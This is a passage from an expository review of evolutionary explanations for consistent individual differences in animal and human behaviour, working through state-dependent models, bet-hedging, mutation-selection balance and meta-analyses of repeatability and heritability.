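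Suppose two fish differ by 10 units of fat, and the leaner one forages enough to make up a fifth of the remaining difference each day. The difference falls to 8 units, then 6.4, and is below 1 after eleven days. An observer who tested the fish on two successive days would find one bold and the other shy, but this difference in behaviour would be gone within two weeks.

Positive feedback instead enlarges differences between individuals. If the fatter fish is better at escaping predators, it can forage more boldly and gain still more fat. If the difference grows by a fifth each day, a difference of 1 unit exceeds 10 after thirteen days. Dingemanse and Wolf describe a model of this kind, based on state-dependent safety. *Animal personality in multiple stressor environments* adds that such feedback should produce the most variation in personality when food and predation are both at intermediate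 levels. It also gives an example involving skill, in which young meerkats in good condition spent more time learning to forage and became better at it.

Feeding with a companion can also make differences in reserves last. In a model by Rands and colleagues that Dingemanse and Wolf review, two animals repeatedly choose between staying in a refuge and going out to feed, and feeding together is safer or more productive than feeding alone. The leaner animal leaves first and returns last, but it remains the leaner one. A chance difference in reserves can therefore make one animal the leader and the other the follower, at least for a while.

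### Caution in animals with more to lose

In 2007 Max Wolf, Sander van Doorn, Olof Leimar and Franz Weissing published a model in which selection itself produces the differences in state. The state is an animal's residual reproductive value, which is the number of offspring it can still expect to have. According to the asset-protection principle, an animal that expects more offspring should take fewer risks, because it loses more by dying. *Adaptive Individual Differences* (Wolf, 2009) reprints the model with two published objections.

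The animals in the model live for two years and can breed at the end of each. All of them feed on a poor resource in the first year, when they can also explore with an inherited intensity x between 0 and 1. An explorer finds a good resource for its second year with probability x, but its chance of breeding in the first year falls to (1 − x)^β. If N animals share a resource of quality f, each produces

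f/(1 + αN)

offspring, so both resources become less rewarding as more animals use them.

In Wolf's main example, f is 3.5 for the good resource and 3 for the poor one, α is 0.005 and β is 1.25. The population settles at 500 thorough explorers (x = 1) and 250 superficial ones (x = 0) in each year's cohort. A thorough explorer has no offspring in its first year and one in its second. A superficial explorer averages half an offspring a year. If thorough explorers became more common, they would crowd the good resource and do worse, so negative frequency dependence keeps both types in the population.

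An animal that explored with an intermediate intensity would have

1 + ½[(1 − x)^β − (1 − x)]

offspring over its life. This is less than 1 whenever β is greater than 1. With x = 0.5, for example, it would have 0.96.

Between the two breeding seasons, the animals face risky decisions. In one, a bold animal has a 10 per cent chance of dying but gains 0.1 offspring if it survives. A thorough explorer expects one offspring in its second year, and boldness would reduce this to 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. A superficial explorer expects only 0.5, which boldness would raise to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54.

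Contests over a resource have a similar effect. When two hawks fight over a prize worth 0.1 offspring, the loser dies half the time. A thorough explorer should fight only if fewer than about 21 per cent of its opponents are hawks, whereas a superficial explorer should fight if fewer than about 41 per cent are. Roughly a third of the population are superficial explorers, so the population can settle into a state where they all play hawk and all the thorough explorers play dove.

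In the simulations, superficial explorers evolved to be aggressive in both of two successive contests, although separate genes controlled behaviour in each game and would have allowed them to fight in one and yield in the other. When one game involved a predator and the other a rival, they became both bold and aggressive. Wolf and colleagues also simulated a sexual population in which five genes of small effect influenced each trait. Exploration then varied continuously instead of splitting into two types, but boldness and aggression still had an average correlation of 0.65.

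Wolf and colleagues' model explains more than most state-based models. Competition creates and maintains the differences in future prospects, and those prospects make consistent behaviour worthwhile. But the consistency depends on a single early choice with lasting consequences. Wolf and colleagues also said that their model does not explain every kind of personality difference, such as differences in cooperativeness. They did expect the principle to apply to guarding a nest or defending a brood. It should also apply to any other cooperative act that risks an animal's life, in which case animals with poor prospects would be the most likely to help.

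### Would the types arise from a uniform population?

Massol and Crochet (2008), in *Do animal personalities emerge?*, objected that the emergence of two types depends on β, which sets how strongly exploration reduces breeding in the first year. The original proof shows that thorough and superficial explorers can resist intermediate mutants once both types are present, but not that a uniform population would split into them. Small mutations are enough to cause the split when β = 1.25, because there is an evolutionary branching point, but when β = 2 there is none, and evolution in small steps leads to a population of thorough explorers.

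Wolf and colleagues replied with 1,100 new simulations, which covered values of β from 1 to 10 and a range of starting points. Both types emerged in every simulation. When β = 2, a mutant with x = 0.9 in a population of thorough explorers has about 0.99 offspring and dies out, but a mutant with x = 0.5 has about 1.14 and spreads. A mutant can invade if its x is below 0.83. Mutations in these simulations had a standard deviation of 0.3, so jumps large enough to invade were common.

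They argued that this was realistic, since natural populations already contain considerable genetic variation and a single mutation in a regulatory pathway can have a large effect. That is plausible for a trait that works like a switch. But when trade-offs are strong, selection can split the population only if mutation produces animals that differ from the rest by at least a sixth of the range of exploration. Some of the populations on Hauert and Doebeli's grid similarly diversified only with large mutations.

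### Would the differences last?

The other objection concerns stability within a lifetime. In *Evolution of animal personalities*, McElreath, Luttbeg and colleagues (2007) argued that asset protection is a negative feedback, because animals with poor prospects take risks and those that survive acquire assets worth protecting.

Suppose, using the numbers above, that a superficial explorer could take the predator gamble repeatedly, and each success added 0.1 to the offspring it expected in its second year. After four successes it would expect 0.9 instead of 0.5. A fifth gamble would give it 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9, so it would gain nothing from boldness and would be almost as cautious as a thorough explorer. McElreath and colleagues concluded that the types would persist only if lives were short or if the early choice mattered far more than later risks, and that neither condition seems to fit long-lived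 animals such as humans.

They also reproduced the model and found payoffs for which the link between boldness and aggression disappears. When the contest is worth much more than the food gained under predation risk, no animal is bold, because each needs to survive until the contest.

Wolf and colleagues replied that gains don't always give an animal more future reproduction to protect, because it may use them to breed immediately. Early "career decisions" may also matter more than everyday risks, and animals that repeatedly choose between present and future reproduction can restore the differences that risky behaviour reduces. They accepted that convergence sometimes occurs, and cited hover wasps, which become more cautious as they get closer to inheriting the breeding position.

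Dingemanse and Wolf add a case involving cooperation, in which an animal takes risks for its relatives. The benefit goes to the relatives and does not improve the animal's own prospects. A helper with poor prospects can therefore keep defending the group without ever gaining more to lose.

The feedback can even become positive. An unpublished chapter of Wolf's thesis, written with van Doorn, Leimar and Weissing, analyses how the timing of benefits matters. Suppose risky actions produce offspring now, while safer ones improve later reproduction. An animal that takes a risk then has less future reproduction to lose, which makes the next risk more attractive, while a cautious animal has more to lose and so more reason to stay cautious. Consistently risk-prone and risk-averse types can then coexist even if all animals begin with the same state and prospects, although this result depends on the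 assumed link between risk and timing.

### How experience turns mixers into types

Experience may be the simplest state that behaviour can change. Wolf, van Doorn and Weissing studied its effect on responsiveness in *Evolutionary emergence of responsive and unresponsive personalities* (2008). As in the model of Cavailles and colleagues, responding to the environment becomes less beneficial as more animals do it. The 2008 model adds the possibility that responding once makes it easier for an animal to respond again.

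In its main example, animals choose between two patches. Patch A supplies 0.8 units of food per animal in the population in one environment and 0.3 in the other, while patch B supplies 0.2 and 0.7. Animals in the same patch share the food equally. Unresponsive animals cannot tell which environment they are in, and responsive ones give up 0.2 units of food to find out. In a population without responsive animals, every animal chooses patch A 55 per cent of the time and gets 1 unit on average. A rare responsive animal gets about 1.5 units before the 0.2 is subtracted. When 32 per cent of animals are responsive, their advantage before the subtraction has fallen to 0.2 units, the same amount they give up.

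The same animals then play a hawk–dove game over a resource worth 2 in some places and 8 in others, where injury subtracts 10 from an animal's payoff. They can again give up 0.2 to find out the resource's value, and 44 per cent do so at equilibrium. If experience makes no difference, the decisions in the two games are independent. All animals can follow the same mixed strategy, responding with a probability of 0.32 in the first game and 0.44 in the second, and none gains by being responsive in both.

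If having responded in the first game reduces the cost in the second by just 0.001, inexperienced animals are still indifferent at the equilibrium, because their benefit from responding equals their cost. Experienced animals have a slightly lower cost, so all of them respond again. They make up 32 per cent of the population, and only 18 per cent of the others have to respond to bring the total to 44 per cent. With a reduction of 0.1, which Wolf and colleagues used in their simulations, about 42 per cent respond in the first game. All of these respond again, compared with roughly 4 per cent of the rest.

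Wolf and colleagues proved that if experience raises the payoff from responding, even slightly, experienced animals become more likely to respond than inexperienced ones. As in purification, tiny private differences settle a choice between equally good options, but here the animal's own behaviour creates the difference. The weakness is also the same, because when experience raises the payoff by 0.001, an animal gains only 0.001 by being consistent.

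An animal's responsiveness is stable in this model, though it need not look like a fixed habit. Responsive animals change patches when the environment changes, and unresponsive ones choose at random, so both appear flexible. If moving between patches reduces fitness, however, unresponsive animals do best to stay where they are, so some will always use patch A and others always patch B.

Consistent responsiveness also creates correlations between unrelated behaviours, because responsive animals in the same place all make the same pair of choices. In the simulations, the correlation between patch choice and aggression was positive in some combinations of environments and negative in others. This could help explain why boldness and aggression are correlated in stickleback populations exposed to many predators but not in safer ones.

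### From responding to cooperating

The argument does not depend on what the two actions are. Dingemanse and Wolf point out that it should apply to cooperating and defecting if animals make the choice repeatedly, frequency-dependent selection maintains both actions, and experience with an action increases the payoff from repeating it. The snowdrift game meets the second condition, but the one-shot prisoner's dilemma does not, so a small benefit of practice would not keep cooperators in the population.

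Take the snowdrift game in which a clear road is worth 3 and the digging costs 2, and let each driver play it twice with random partners. Suppose that a driver who dug the first time has learned how to do it and saves 0.1 when digging again. The total payoffs at equilibrium are:

| Driver's choices | Experience has no effect | Experience saves 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Digs both times | 3.00 | 3.15 |
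| Sits both times | 3.00 | 3.15 |
| Digs once and sits once | 3.00 | 3.10 |

With the saving, 52.5 per cent of drivers dig twice, the others never dig, and anyone who switches loses 0.05. The drivers who never dig keep sitting because enough practised diggers already clear the road, not because they have learned anything or have a special ability to sit.

In this model, selection comes close to producing stable differences on its own. Unlike the responsiveness model, it does not need a varying environment. The drivers can be genetically identical, begin in the same state and differ only by chance in who digs first. Selection only has to produce a rule such as "do again what you have practised". But practice must improve cooperation, which is plausible for feeding young or hunting together and less so for sharing food.

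### Taking different roles to avoid conflict

Ralph Bergmüller and Michael Taborsky proposed in 2010 that an animal's place in its group can also keep its behaviour stable. Their theory of social niche specialisation borrows from ecology the idea that competing species can coexist more easily if they use different resources. Members of a group also compete, for instance over food, mates or the chance to breed. If they take different roles, they compete less, and each may do best to keep its role once the others have adjusted to it.

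Suppose two helpers at a nest can each guard it or feed the young. Each gets a payoff of 3 when they do different jobs, but only 2 when they choose the same job and quarrel. If both choose at random every day, they choose the same job half the time and average 2.5. If one always guards and the other always feeds, both get 3. Any initial difference, such as which helper was born first, can determine which job each one takes. Practice may then make each better at its own job, which adds the positive feedback of the 2008 model.

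This theory suits cooperative behaviour better than models of boldness do, because it concerns the division of work within groups. It also predicts that individuals will differ more the longer they live with the same companions, which researchers have since tested experimentally. But Bergmüller and Taborsky's argument is verbal, with no formal model, so it does not specify how large the conflict has to be or how many roles a group can support. It also leaves open whether an animal would keep its role in a new group. If the animal took whichever job was free, its consistency would be a property of the group more than of the individual, as with the partners in Nowak's simulations who each kept repeating their last move.

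### How much of personality do measured states explain?

If lasting differences in state cause lasting differences in behaviour, the two should be correlated across individuals. Niemelä and Dingemanse tested this in a 2018 meta-analysis covering metabolic rate, hormone levels, body weight and body size. Animals that were more aggressive, bold, exploratory or active tended to have higher values of these measures. But state and behaviour shared only about 5 per cent of the variation among individuals, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.22. For a behaviour with a repeatability of 0.37, that is less than 2 per cent of its total variation.

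Only 22 per cent of the studies that claimed to estimate associations between individuals had done so. The others had not separated lasting differences from day-to-day changes.

Defenders of the theory can reply that very small differences in state are enough, as the 2008 model shows. This reply is weaker than it seems, because a difference with only a small effect on fitness can still predict behaviour very well. Suppose a normally distributed state determines behaviour completely, so that the half of the population above the median is bold and the other half shy. The state would then account for about 64 per cent of the variation in boldness, however narrow its range. Researchers would miss it only if they measured it too imprecisely or did not measure it at all.

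Appealing to unmeasured states is a better defence, though it is as hard to refute here as in the model of Cavailles and colleagues. In the snowdrift example, the decisive state is whether a driver has dug before, which measuring weight or hormones would not reveal. Several states may also act together. If thirteen independent states contributed equally to the choice between bold and shy behaviour, each would account for about 5 per cent of the variation. Niemelä and Dingemanse themselves listed combined and nonlinear effects among the possible explanations, along with causes outside the body and poorly designed tests. The meta-analysis therefore counts against explanations based on any one of the usual physiological measures, but leaves those based on experience or social role largely untested.

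*State dependence explains individual variation in nest defence behaviour* (de Jong, Nicolaus and colleagues, 2021) uses 4,353 observations of 465 female barnacle geese on Spitsbergen over 15 breeding seasons. For each observation, a person walked slowly towards a goose on her nest and counted the paces left to the nest when she fled. Females differed consistently both within and between years. They also let the person come closer as the season advanced and as they grew older, which fits asset protection, because late or old breeders have fewer chances to replace a lost brood.

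The change occurred within individual females, so it did not simply result from shy geese disappearing. Geese might also have become used to people, so de Jong and colleagues accounted for the number of earlier visits, although the effect of visits is hard to separate fully from those of age and season. The study supports the rule that animals take more risks when they have less to lose. But age and season change for every goose, so they explain why a female becomes bolder but much less of why she differs from another female of the same age on the same date. Other evidence for the rule is mixed. *Body mass and sex, but not breeding condition and season* found no effect of breeding condition or season on exploration in yellow-necked mice.

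Planas-Sitjà and Ioannou (2025), in *State-behaviour feedbacks between boldness and food intake shape escape responses in fish*, directly examined one possible feedback loop. They tested wild-caught sticklebacks on three days in a tank with food, a refuge and a model heron that attacked automatically. Fish that left the refuge sooner ate more bloodworms, and the time they took to leave had a repeatability of 0.37. Bold fish also reacted faster to the heron than shy fish that had eaten the same amount.

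Bold fish ate more and were better at escaping, which looks like the start of a positive feedback. But eating slowed the escape of both bold and shy fish, so bold fish lost part of their advantage by eating more. Three days were too few to show whether the extra food would eventually make bold fish larger, safer and bolder still. Planas-Sitjà and Ioannou describe earlier support for such feedbacks as relatively weak, and their own results suggest that a single meal can make an animal less safe even if long-term growth would make it safer.

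## Models of variation from mutation, changing environments and chance

Behaviour can also vary in a population where unusual behaviour brings no social advantage, because mutation keeps introducing new variants, conditions differ between places and years, and no two animals develop in the same way. In some earlier models, mutation supplied the small differences that observers then enlarged. Other explanations of personality rely on mutation, the environment or chance alone.

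### Mutations that selection has not yet removed

Suppose a mutation makes animals slightly too timid or too generous for their own good. Selection removes copies of this harmful variant, but new mutations replace them. If the gene mutates at a rate μ per generation and carriers have a fitness lower by a fraction s, a variant with a low frequency q loses about sq per generation and gains about μ. The two balance when

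q ≈ μ/s.

With a mutation rate of 1 in 100,000 and a 1 per cent loss of fitness, the variant's frequency, q, is 0.001. Each animal has two copies of the gene, so about two animals in a thousand carry the variant, and a trait that depended on this gene alone would hardly vary.

A trait that depends on many genes, however, can vary a good deal within a population even when 99.9 per cent of the copies of each gene are normal. If 1,000 such genes affect the trait, the average animal carries two harmful variants, while about 14 per cent of animals carry none and another 14 per cent carry four or more.

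Mutation–selection balance attributes variation to harmful mutations that selection has not yet removed, so selection neither creates nor maintains it. This easily explains consistent behaviour, because an animal keeps its genes for life, but it also implies that many behavioural types are mildly defective. Animals with more of the harmful variants should leave fewer offspring, and a type should do no better when it becomes rarer. Many harmful variants have an effect only in animals that inherit two copies, which happens more often when the parents are related. Another test is therefore whether the offspring of relatives differ from other animals in the harmful direction, as they should.

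### Differences between habitats

Different places can favour different behaviour, but this makes neighbours differ only if animals are imperfectly matched to their habitats. Wolf and Weissing point out that if all animals found the habitat that suited them, or adjusted perfectly to wherever they lived, those in any one habitat would behave alike.

Their example is the bluegill sunfish of North American lakes. Some of these fish feed in a way that works best near the shore, others in a way that works best in open water, and most live in the habitat that suits them. The two kinds also differ slightly in the size and placement of their fins, which helps explain why individuals keep their feeding habits. Biologists studied sunfish for many years without noticing that these differences were adaptive.

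Suppose a lake has room for equal numbers of adults near the shore and in open water, and its fish are either shore specialists or open-water specialists. Four fifths of the young of each type settle in the right habitat, and those in the wrong one are half as likely to survive. If the types are equally common, 89 per cent of the survivors near the shore are shore specialists and 11 per cent are open-water specialists.

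Crowding within each habitat keeps both types in the lake. If shore specialists became very rare, nearly all their competitors near the shore would be poorly suited to it, and the specialists would multiply about fourfold in a generation. This advantage of rarity comes from the limited space in each habitat, not from a social game. If all the fish competed for the same places across the whole lake, both types would have an average relative survival of 0.9 whatever their proportions, and any slight advantage would let one type replace the other.

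A flexible genotype could also end the coexistence. If its carriers developed the right behaviour in either habitat, it would displace both specialists unless flexibility reduced survival by more than a tenth.

In this model, selection maintains the types. It can also create them if specialists do better than any compromise, but the habitats must already differ. Biologists could test the explanation by moving animals between habitats. Each type should do better than the other in its own habitat and worse in the other's.

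### Changes from year to year

Changes over time have a different effect, because all genotypes live through the same years. Suppose wet and dry years alternate and each generation lives for one year. Wet-year specialists leave 2 offspring each in a wet year and 0.5 in a dry one, and dry-year specialists do the reverse. Over two years, the number of each type is multiplied by 2 × 0.5 = 1.

If wet-year and dry-year specialists start in equal numbers, the wet-year specialists make up 80 per cent of the population after a wet year and 50 per cent again after a dry one. But nothing stops a slightly inferior type from declining. If dry-year specialists left 1.9 offspring in dry years instead of 2, their share would fall from half to about 7 per cent within a century and keep falling.

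As Wolf and Weissing explain, overlapping generations can change this result. Suppose that 80 per cent of adults survive each year regardless of conditions, and young animals compete for the places of those that die. A rare type produces four times as many young per adult as the common type in its good years, and a quarter as many in its bad years. It therefore multiplies by 0.8 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6 in a good year and by 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85 in a bad one, or by 1.36 over the two years. Either type can recover from rarity because its long-lived adults survive the years when its young do badly.

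To explain why the types persist, a biologist would therefore have to show that a type tends to recover when it becomes rare. Evidence that different types do best in different years, as in one well-known study of great tits, is not enough on its own.

Disturbance can have a similar effect in a species that occupies many sites. Some animals are good at colonising empty places but do badly in crowded ones. After colonisers fill a site, selection there favours animals that cope better with crowding, so a researcher who studied only that site might conclude that colonisers were dying out. The species keeps both types as long as storms, fires or other accidents open up new sites.

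### One genotype, several kinds of offspring

As the comparison of mixers and pure types showed, a lineage that produces both types can outgrow one that produces a single type when conditions fluctuate. Biologists call this bet-hedging. In the example of wet and dry years, lineages that start with 100 animals each develop as follows:

| Lineage | After a wet year | After a dry year | After a wet year | After a dry year |
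|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet-year specialists only | 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Dry-year specialists only | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Half of each | 125 | 156 | 195 | 244 |

The mixed lineage grows by a factor of 1.25 every year, because half its members leave 2 offspring and half leave 0.5. After 20 years it is 87 times its original size. The pure lineages have the same average yearly factor, (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25, but growth multiplies from year to year, so each bad year cancels out a good one. A bet-hedging lineage grows more slowly in good years but does better in bad ones. Desert plants can benefit in the same way if some of their seeds sprout after the first rain and others wait in case a drought follows.

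Selection can both create and maintain this kind of variation. A genotype that produced 90 per cent wet-year specialists and 10 per cent dry-year specialists would already grow by 20 per cent every two years, so variability could evolve gradually in a uniform population. But this works only if animals cannot wait and adjust their behaviour to the year, since a fully flexible animal would leave 2 offspring every year.

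Under bet-hedging, a wet-year specialist's offspring are as likely to be dry-year specialists as any other individual's offspring. Wolf and Weissing note that bet-hedging therefore cannot explain why personality is moderately heritable.

### Fruit flies and the Boston weather

In *Variability in thermal and phototactic preferences in Drosophila*, Kain, Zhang and colleagues (2015) asked whether bet-hedging could explain why some fruit flies seek warmth and others avoid it. They bred flies from a single female caught in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and placed 219 of them in separate tubes, each half lit and half shaded. Over about four hours, they repeatedly disturbed the flies and photographed where each one settled.

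The flies chose the light 32 per cent of the time on average, and differences between individuals accounted for about 44 per cent of the variance. Scores a day apart had a correlation of 0.71. In a similar test with a temperature gradient, individuals' preferences had a standard deviation of 1.4°C and a correlation of 0.48 between days.

Warmth speeds up a fly's development, up to about 25°C, but shortens its adult life. Kain and colleagues simulated populations that faced this trade-off during a typical Boston breeding season, from April to October. In one version, flies inherited exactly their mother's temperature preference. In the other, each fly received a random preference from the range the researchers had measured.

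Populations with random preferences ended the season about 2 per cent larger than those with hereditary preferences. When preferences were hereditary, the cool spring favoured families that sought warmth, and these families then did badly in the summer heat. At a constant temperature, the advantage of random preferences disappeared.

Kain and colleagues then used a version of the model without chance effects and entered Boston's recorded temperatures and cloud cover for 2007 to 2010. The advantage of bet-hedging fell to about 0.2 per cent a season. Bet-hedging did better in 68 per cent of 3,000 simulated seasons with realistic weather, and its small gains accumulated over many seasons. An average temperature 2°C higher was enough to favour inherited preferences instead.

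These results show that bet-hedging could be advantageous, but only by a small margin that depends on the assumptions. Kain and colleagues did not know the birth and death rates of wild flies, so they chose values that kept the population size steady and the average preference unchanged over a season. Assuming perfect inheritance also probably exaggerates how far a real population would shift in spring. If preference were only partly heritable, the disadvantage of inheritance would be smaller.

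They also bred from pairs that strongly preferred light and pairs that strongly preferred shade. The offspring of both had the same average preference, which gave an estimated heritability of −0.026 with a standard error of 0.048. This is weak evidence for bet-hedging, because the parents came from a line that had gone through ten generations of brother–sister mating, which removes most genetic differences. Heritability would therefore have been close to zero in any case, and Kain and colleagues cite evidence that both preferences are heritable in outbred populations. It is more informative that inbreeding did not narrow the range of preferences. Flies with nearly identical genes and upbringing still differed, and kept their differences from one day to the next.

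### Chance in development

Lasting differences in behaviour can arise by chance and need not be useful. Molecules in a cell collide at random, and growing nerve cells may connect slightly differently even in animals with the same genes and surroundings. If these variations affect behaviour and last, they produce behavioural types without selection. This developmental noise is therefore the null explanation that an adaptive account of non-inherited differences has to improve on.

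Selection may fail to remove random variation in behaviour because the variation does little harm. Suppose that fitness falls with the square of an animal's distance from the best behaviour, and that an animal one unit away loses 1 per cent of its fitness. Random variation around the best behaviour with a standard deviation of half a unit then reduces average fitness by only 0.25 per cent. Making development more precise could easily reduce fitness by more than that.

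Chance also acts outside the body. Wolf and Weissing mention animals that happen to grow up in a rich environment, find a good source of food or catch a parasite. Experimenters can reduce such differences in experience by raising animals in identical conditions. If genetically identical animals raised this way still differ consistently, noise within development becomes a more likely cause.

Noise and bet-hedging are hard to tell apart in a single population, because both produce lasting differences that offspring do not inherit. Comparing how much populations vary in different environments is a better test. In the model of Kain and colleagues, populations did best with an intermediate range of preferences, and bet-hedging was more advantageous where the seasons differed strongly. If bet-hedging explains the variation, flies from Boston should vary more than flies from the mild coast of central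 California, even after both have lived in the same laboratory for generations. Noise alone gives no reason to expect this. Such a difference can evolve only if genes affect how much a genotype's offspring vary. In 2015, Julien Ayroles and colleagues found that genes do affect how much individual flies vary in their tendency to turn left or right.

### The dispute over human personality

Human personality is moderately heritable, so bet-hedging and developmental noise cannot explain all of its variation. Evolutionary psychologists disagree about why the inherited differences persist.

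Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, argued that most personality differences are not adaptations. A complex strategy needs many parts that work together, and therefore many genes, which sexual reproduction shuffles every generation. If a cooperative strategy required particular variants of ten genes on different chromosomes, and a woman had one copy of each variant, only one in 1,024 of her eggs would contain the full set. A population could not keep two such strategies intact if they depended on different sets of genes, so the genes for complex adaptations should be nearly the same in everyone.

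Heritable differences must then have another source. Tooby and Cosmides proposed mutation and a side effect of disease. Parasites adapt to their hosts' most common proteins, which gives people with rare proteins an advantage. Selection therefore maintains many versions of the same proteins, some of which may happen to affect behaviour. Everyone might have the same psychological mechanism for aggression, for example, but some people would have "a shorter fuse" because of protein differences that evolved as a defence against infection. Selection would maintain these genetic variants because they protect against parasites, not because they affect temper.

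On this view, high heritability is usually a sign that a difference is not an adaptation. Having two legs is an adaptation, but its heritability is practically zero because the relevant genes hardly vary. Tooby and Cosmides allowed that frequency-dependent selection could maintain alternative social strategies, including cooperators and defectors, and that a single gene could switch between them. But they expected the switch to depend mostly on the environment or an individual's own circumstances. They would look for evidence of an adaptive type in several traits that vary together in a way that makes sense, such as aggression in large, strong people and restraint in small, weak ones.

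Their argument works well against inherited types that need many coordinated parts, although a supergene can keep the genes for those parts together. They thought that genetic systems do not link all the genes for a design into one unit that escapes shuffling, but the supergene of the white-throated sparrow comes close to doing so. The argument is weaker against differences of degree. In the continuous snowdrift game and the trust game, the types differ only in how much they invest or how often they cooperate, so shuffling genes may blur the differences but does not break up a complicated mechanism.

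Daniel Nettle argued for a more adaptive explanation of personality variation in *The Evolution of Personality Variation in Humans and Other Animals* (2006). He proposed that each of the "big five" dimensions psychologists use to describe personality (extraversion, neuroticism, openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness) has advantages and disadvantages for fitness. Agreeable people, for instance, get along well with others and make valued partners, but they are easier to exploit and may miss chances to benefit themselves. Neuroticism can make people more alert to danger, but it also brings stress and depression.

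Nettle (2005) had earlier looked for such disadvantages in extraversion. Extraverts were more likely to have been hospitalised for an accident or illness, and extraverted women were more likely to have exposed their children to a step-parent. Nettle suggested that selection was unlikely to eliminate the variation because many genes affect extraversion, the best level probably varies with place and time, and selection may depend on a person's status or on how common a trait is.

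A trade-off alone does not maintain variation, because selection would favour a single best compromise if the benefits and drawbacks were the same for everyone. Nettle's explanation therefore requires the best level to vary, and Wolf and Weissing cite him, for his 2006 article, among researchers who expect a varying environment to promote differences. Whether it does so depends on where animals compete, how long they live and how well they can adjust, as the examples of the lake and the alternating years show.

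In *Evolution, Genes, and Inter-disciplinary Personality Research*, Penke, Denissen and Miller (2007) defended a combined account that they had published the same year. They attributed inherited differences in intelligence mainly to mutation–selection balance, and inherited differences in personality traits to balancing selection across environments that favour different traits. They reasoned that harmful mutations should reduce mental ability in almost any setting, whereas no single level of extraversion or agreeableness is best everywhere.

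They described this account as an initial working model. In *Out of the Armchair*, Bates (2007) objected that they were trying to explain personality from theory instead of data, and that this exaggerated the constraints on evolution. Bates thought that comparing genetic variation across species would reveal more about human evolutionary history. In a later review, *The evolutionary genetics of personality revisited*, Lars Penke and Markus Jokela still favoured balancing selection as the explanation for personality differences. They had become less confident about mutation's role in intelligence, where it clearly matters at the very low end but seems to have surprisingly little effect within the normal range.

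Humans meet some of the conditions under which varying environments can maintain genetic differences. Their generations overlap, and they can choose occupations and companions that suit them, though imperfectly. If this kind of balancing selection maintains personality differences, the same trait should increase reproductive success in some settings and reduce it in others. If harmful mutations cause most of the differences, the traits they produce should reduce reproductive success in nearly all settings, and genomic studies should find that rare variants account for much of the variation.

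## Measurements of consistency and inheritance in animals

Only some of the models require genetic differences, but all must fit what biologists find when they test the same animals more than once. Biologists have published hundreds of estimates of repeatability and heritability, though few concern cooperation.

### Repeatability across species

In 2009 Bell, Hankison and Laskowski combined the repeatabilities published up to July 2008. They left out domestic and zoo animals and found 759 estimates from 114 studies of 98 species. Most studies tested each animal twice, although a few tested the same individuals dozens of times. The average repeatability, weighted towards larger studies, was 0.37, so differences between individuals accounted for a little over a third of the variation in a typical behaviour.

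Repeatability differed a good deal between behaviours. Aggression, mating behaviour and habitat choice were among the most repeatable, and activity, migration and mate preference were among the least. A female that preferred one kind of male in the first test often preferred another kind in the next, perhaps because she had learned from the first test what males were available.

Of the 759 estimates, 475 were for courtship and mate preference, and the analysis had no category for helping or sharing. The closest categories were parental care, measured in eight studies of birds, and friendly contact, measured in one study of greylag geese. The figure of 0.37 is a useful benchmark for animal behaviour in general, but it provides very little evidence about cooperativeness.

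Vertebrates also supplied 65 per cent of the estimates, although they make up only about 5 per cent of animal species. In *Ungeneralizable generalizations*, Dochtermann, Sekhar and Nakagawa recalculated 43 averages from 15 meta-analyses of behaviour, including Bell and colleagues' analysis of repeatability, weighting vertebrates and invertebrates by their actual shares of species. The averages typically changed by about 35 per cent. The change for repeatability may be smaller, because Bell and colleagues found no clear overall difference between vertebrates and invertebrates.

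### How much of the lasting difference is genetic

Heritability and repeatability have the same denominator, the total variance in a behaviour. Dividing one by the other therefore gives the genetic share of the lasting differences:

heritability / repeatability = additive genetic variance / between-individual variance.

Dochtermann, Schwab and Sih (2015), in *The contribution of additive genetic variation to personality variation*, looked for studies that had estimated both heritability and repeatability from the same animals. Of 306 articles on the heritability of behaviour, only 12 had done so. After exclusions, they had 70 pairs of estimates from 10 studies, with an average heritability of 0.14 and an average repeatability of 0.29. Allowing for differences between studies, they estimated that additive genetic differences accounted for 52 per cent of the variation between individuals (95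 per cent confidence interval 33 to 70 per cent).

The 52 per cent average depends on which estimates were included. Dochtermann and colleagues dropped 23 pairs in which heritability exceeded repeatability, since this is normally impossible and probably reflected estimation error. But errors occur in both directions, and removing the pairs with the highest ratios lowers the average. They also dropped negative estimates of heritability, which raises the average. The ratio in the remaining pairs ranged from 0 to 0.96. Only one pair concerned parental effort.

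*The Heritability of Behavior* (Dochtermann, Schwab and colleagues, 2019), a larger analysis of heritability alone, combined 476 estimates from 101 publications. The average was 0.235. Migration and dispersal had the highest average, 0.46, but this came from only 15 estimates. Foraging had one of the lowest, 0.20, and most other behaviours fell between 0.26 and 0.29. Heritability did not differ significantly between wild and domestic animals, or between the field and the laboratory.

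The 2015 analysis estimated the genetic share of personality using only studies that had measured both heritability and repeatability. Dividing the average heritability of 0.235 by the average repeatability of 0.37 gives 64 per cent, but this figure is unreliable because the two averages come from different species and behaviours.

Bet-hedging and developmental chance cannot explain the inherited half of the differences. Inherited strategies, such as the two types produced by evolutionary branching, cannot by themselves explain the rest, which probably comes mostly from lasting environmental effects, with a small contribution from interactions between gene variants.

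However, a heritability of 0.2 is compatible with almost any account of why genetic variation persists. Harmful mutations, an advantage to rare types, or differences between habitats could all maintain that variation. Heritability can also be the same in a population that is losing its variation and in one where selection preserves it. To distinguish these cases, biologists have to measure how well the types survive and reproduce.

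### Lasting surroundings and short intervals

Bell and colleagues found that behaviour was more repeatable in the field than in the laboratory in every part of their data, although they had expected the opposite because field conditions vary more. One possible reason is that wild animals often keep the same surroundings between tests. A bird with a dangerous neighbour may be cautious in both May and June, while a bird of the same temperament in a safer territory is bold both times. This difference between individuals raises measured repeatability, even though it might reverse if the birds swapped territories.

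Early surroundings can also have lasting effects. McPherson, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Predation risk shapes among- and within-individual variation in behavior*, studied poison frog tadpoles on a river island in French Guiana. On four consecutive days, they tested 48 tadpoles from pools with dragonfly larvae, which eat tadpoles, and 169 from pools without them. They measured how far each tadpole swam in an unfamiliar dish and how soon it left a shelter.

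Tadpoles from the dangerous pools differed more from one another in both tests, but their repeatability was not significantly different. Repeatability is the share of total variance that comes from differences between individuals, so it stays the same if the variance between individuals and the variance within them increase in proportion. If these rise from 30 and 70 to 60 and 140, for example, repeatability stays at 0.3. The tadpoles from dangerous pools were also less predictable in when they left the shelter.

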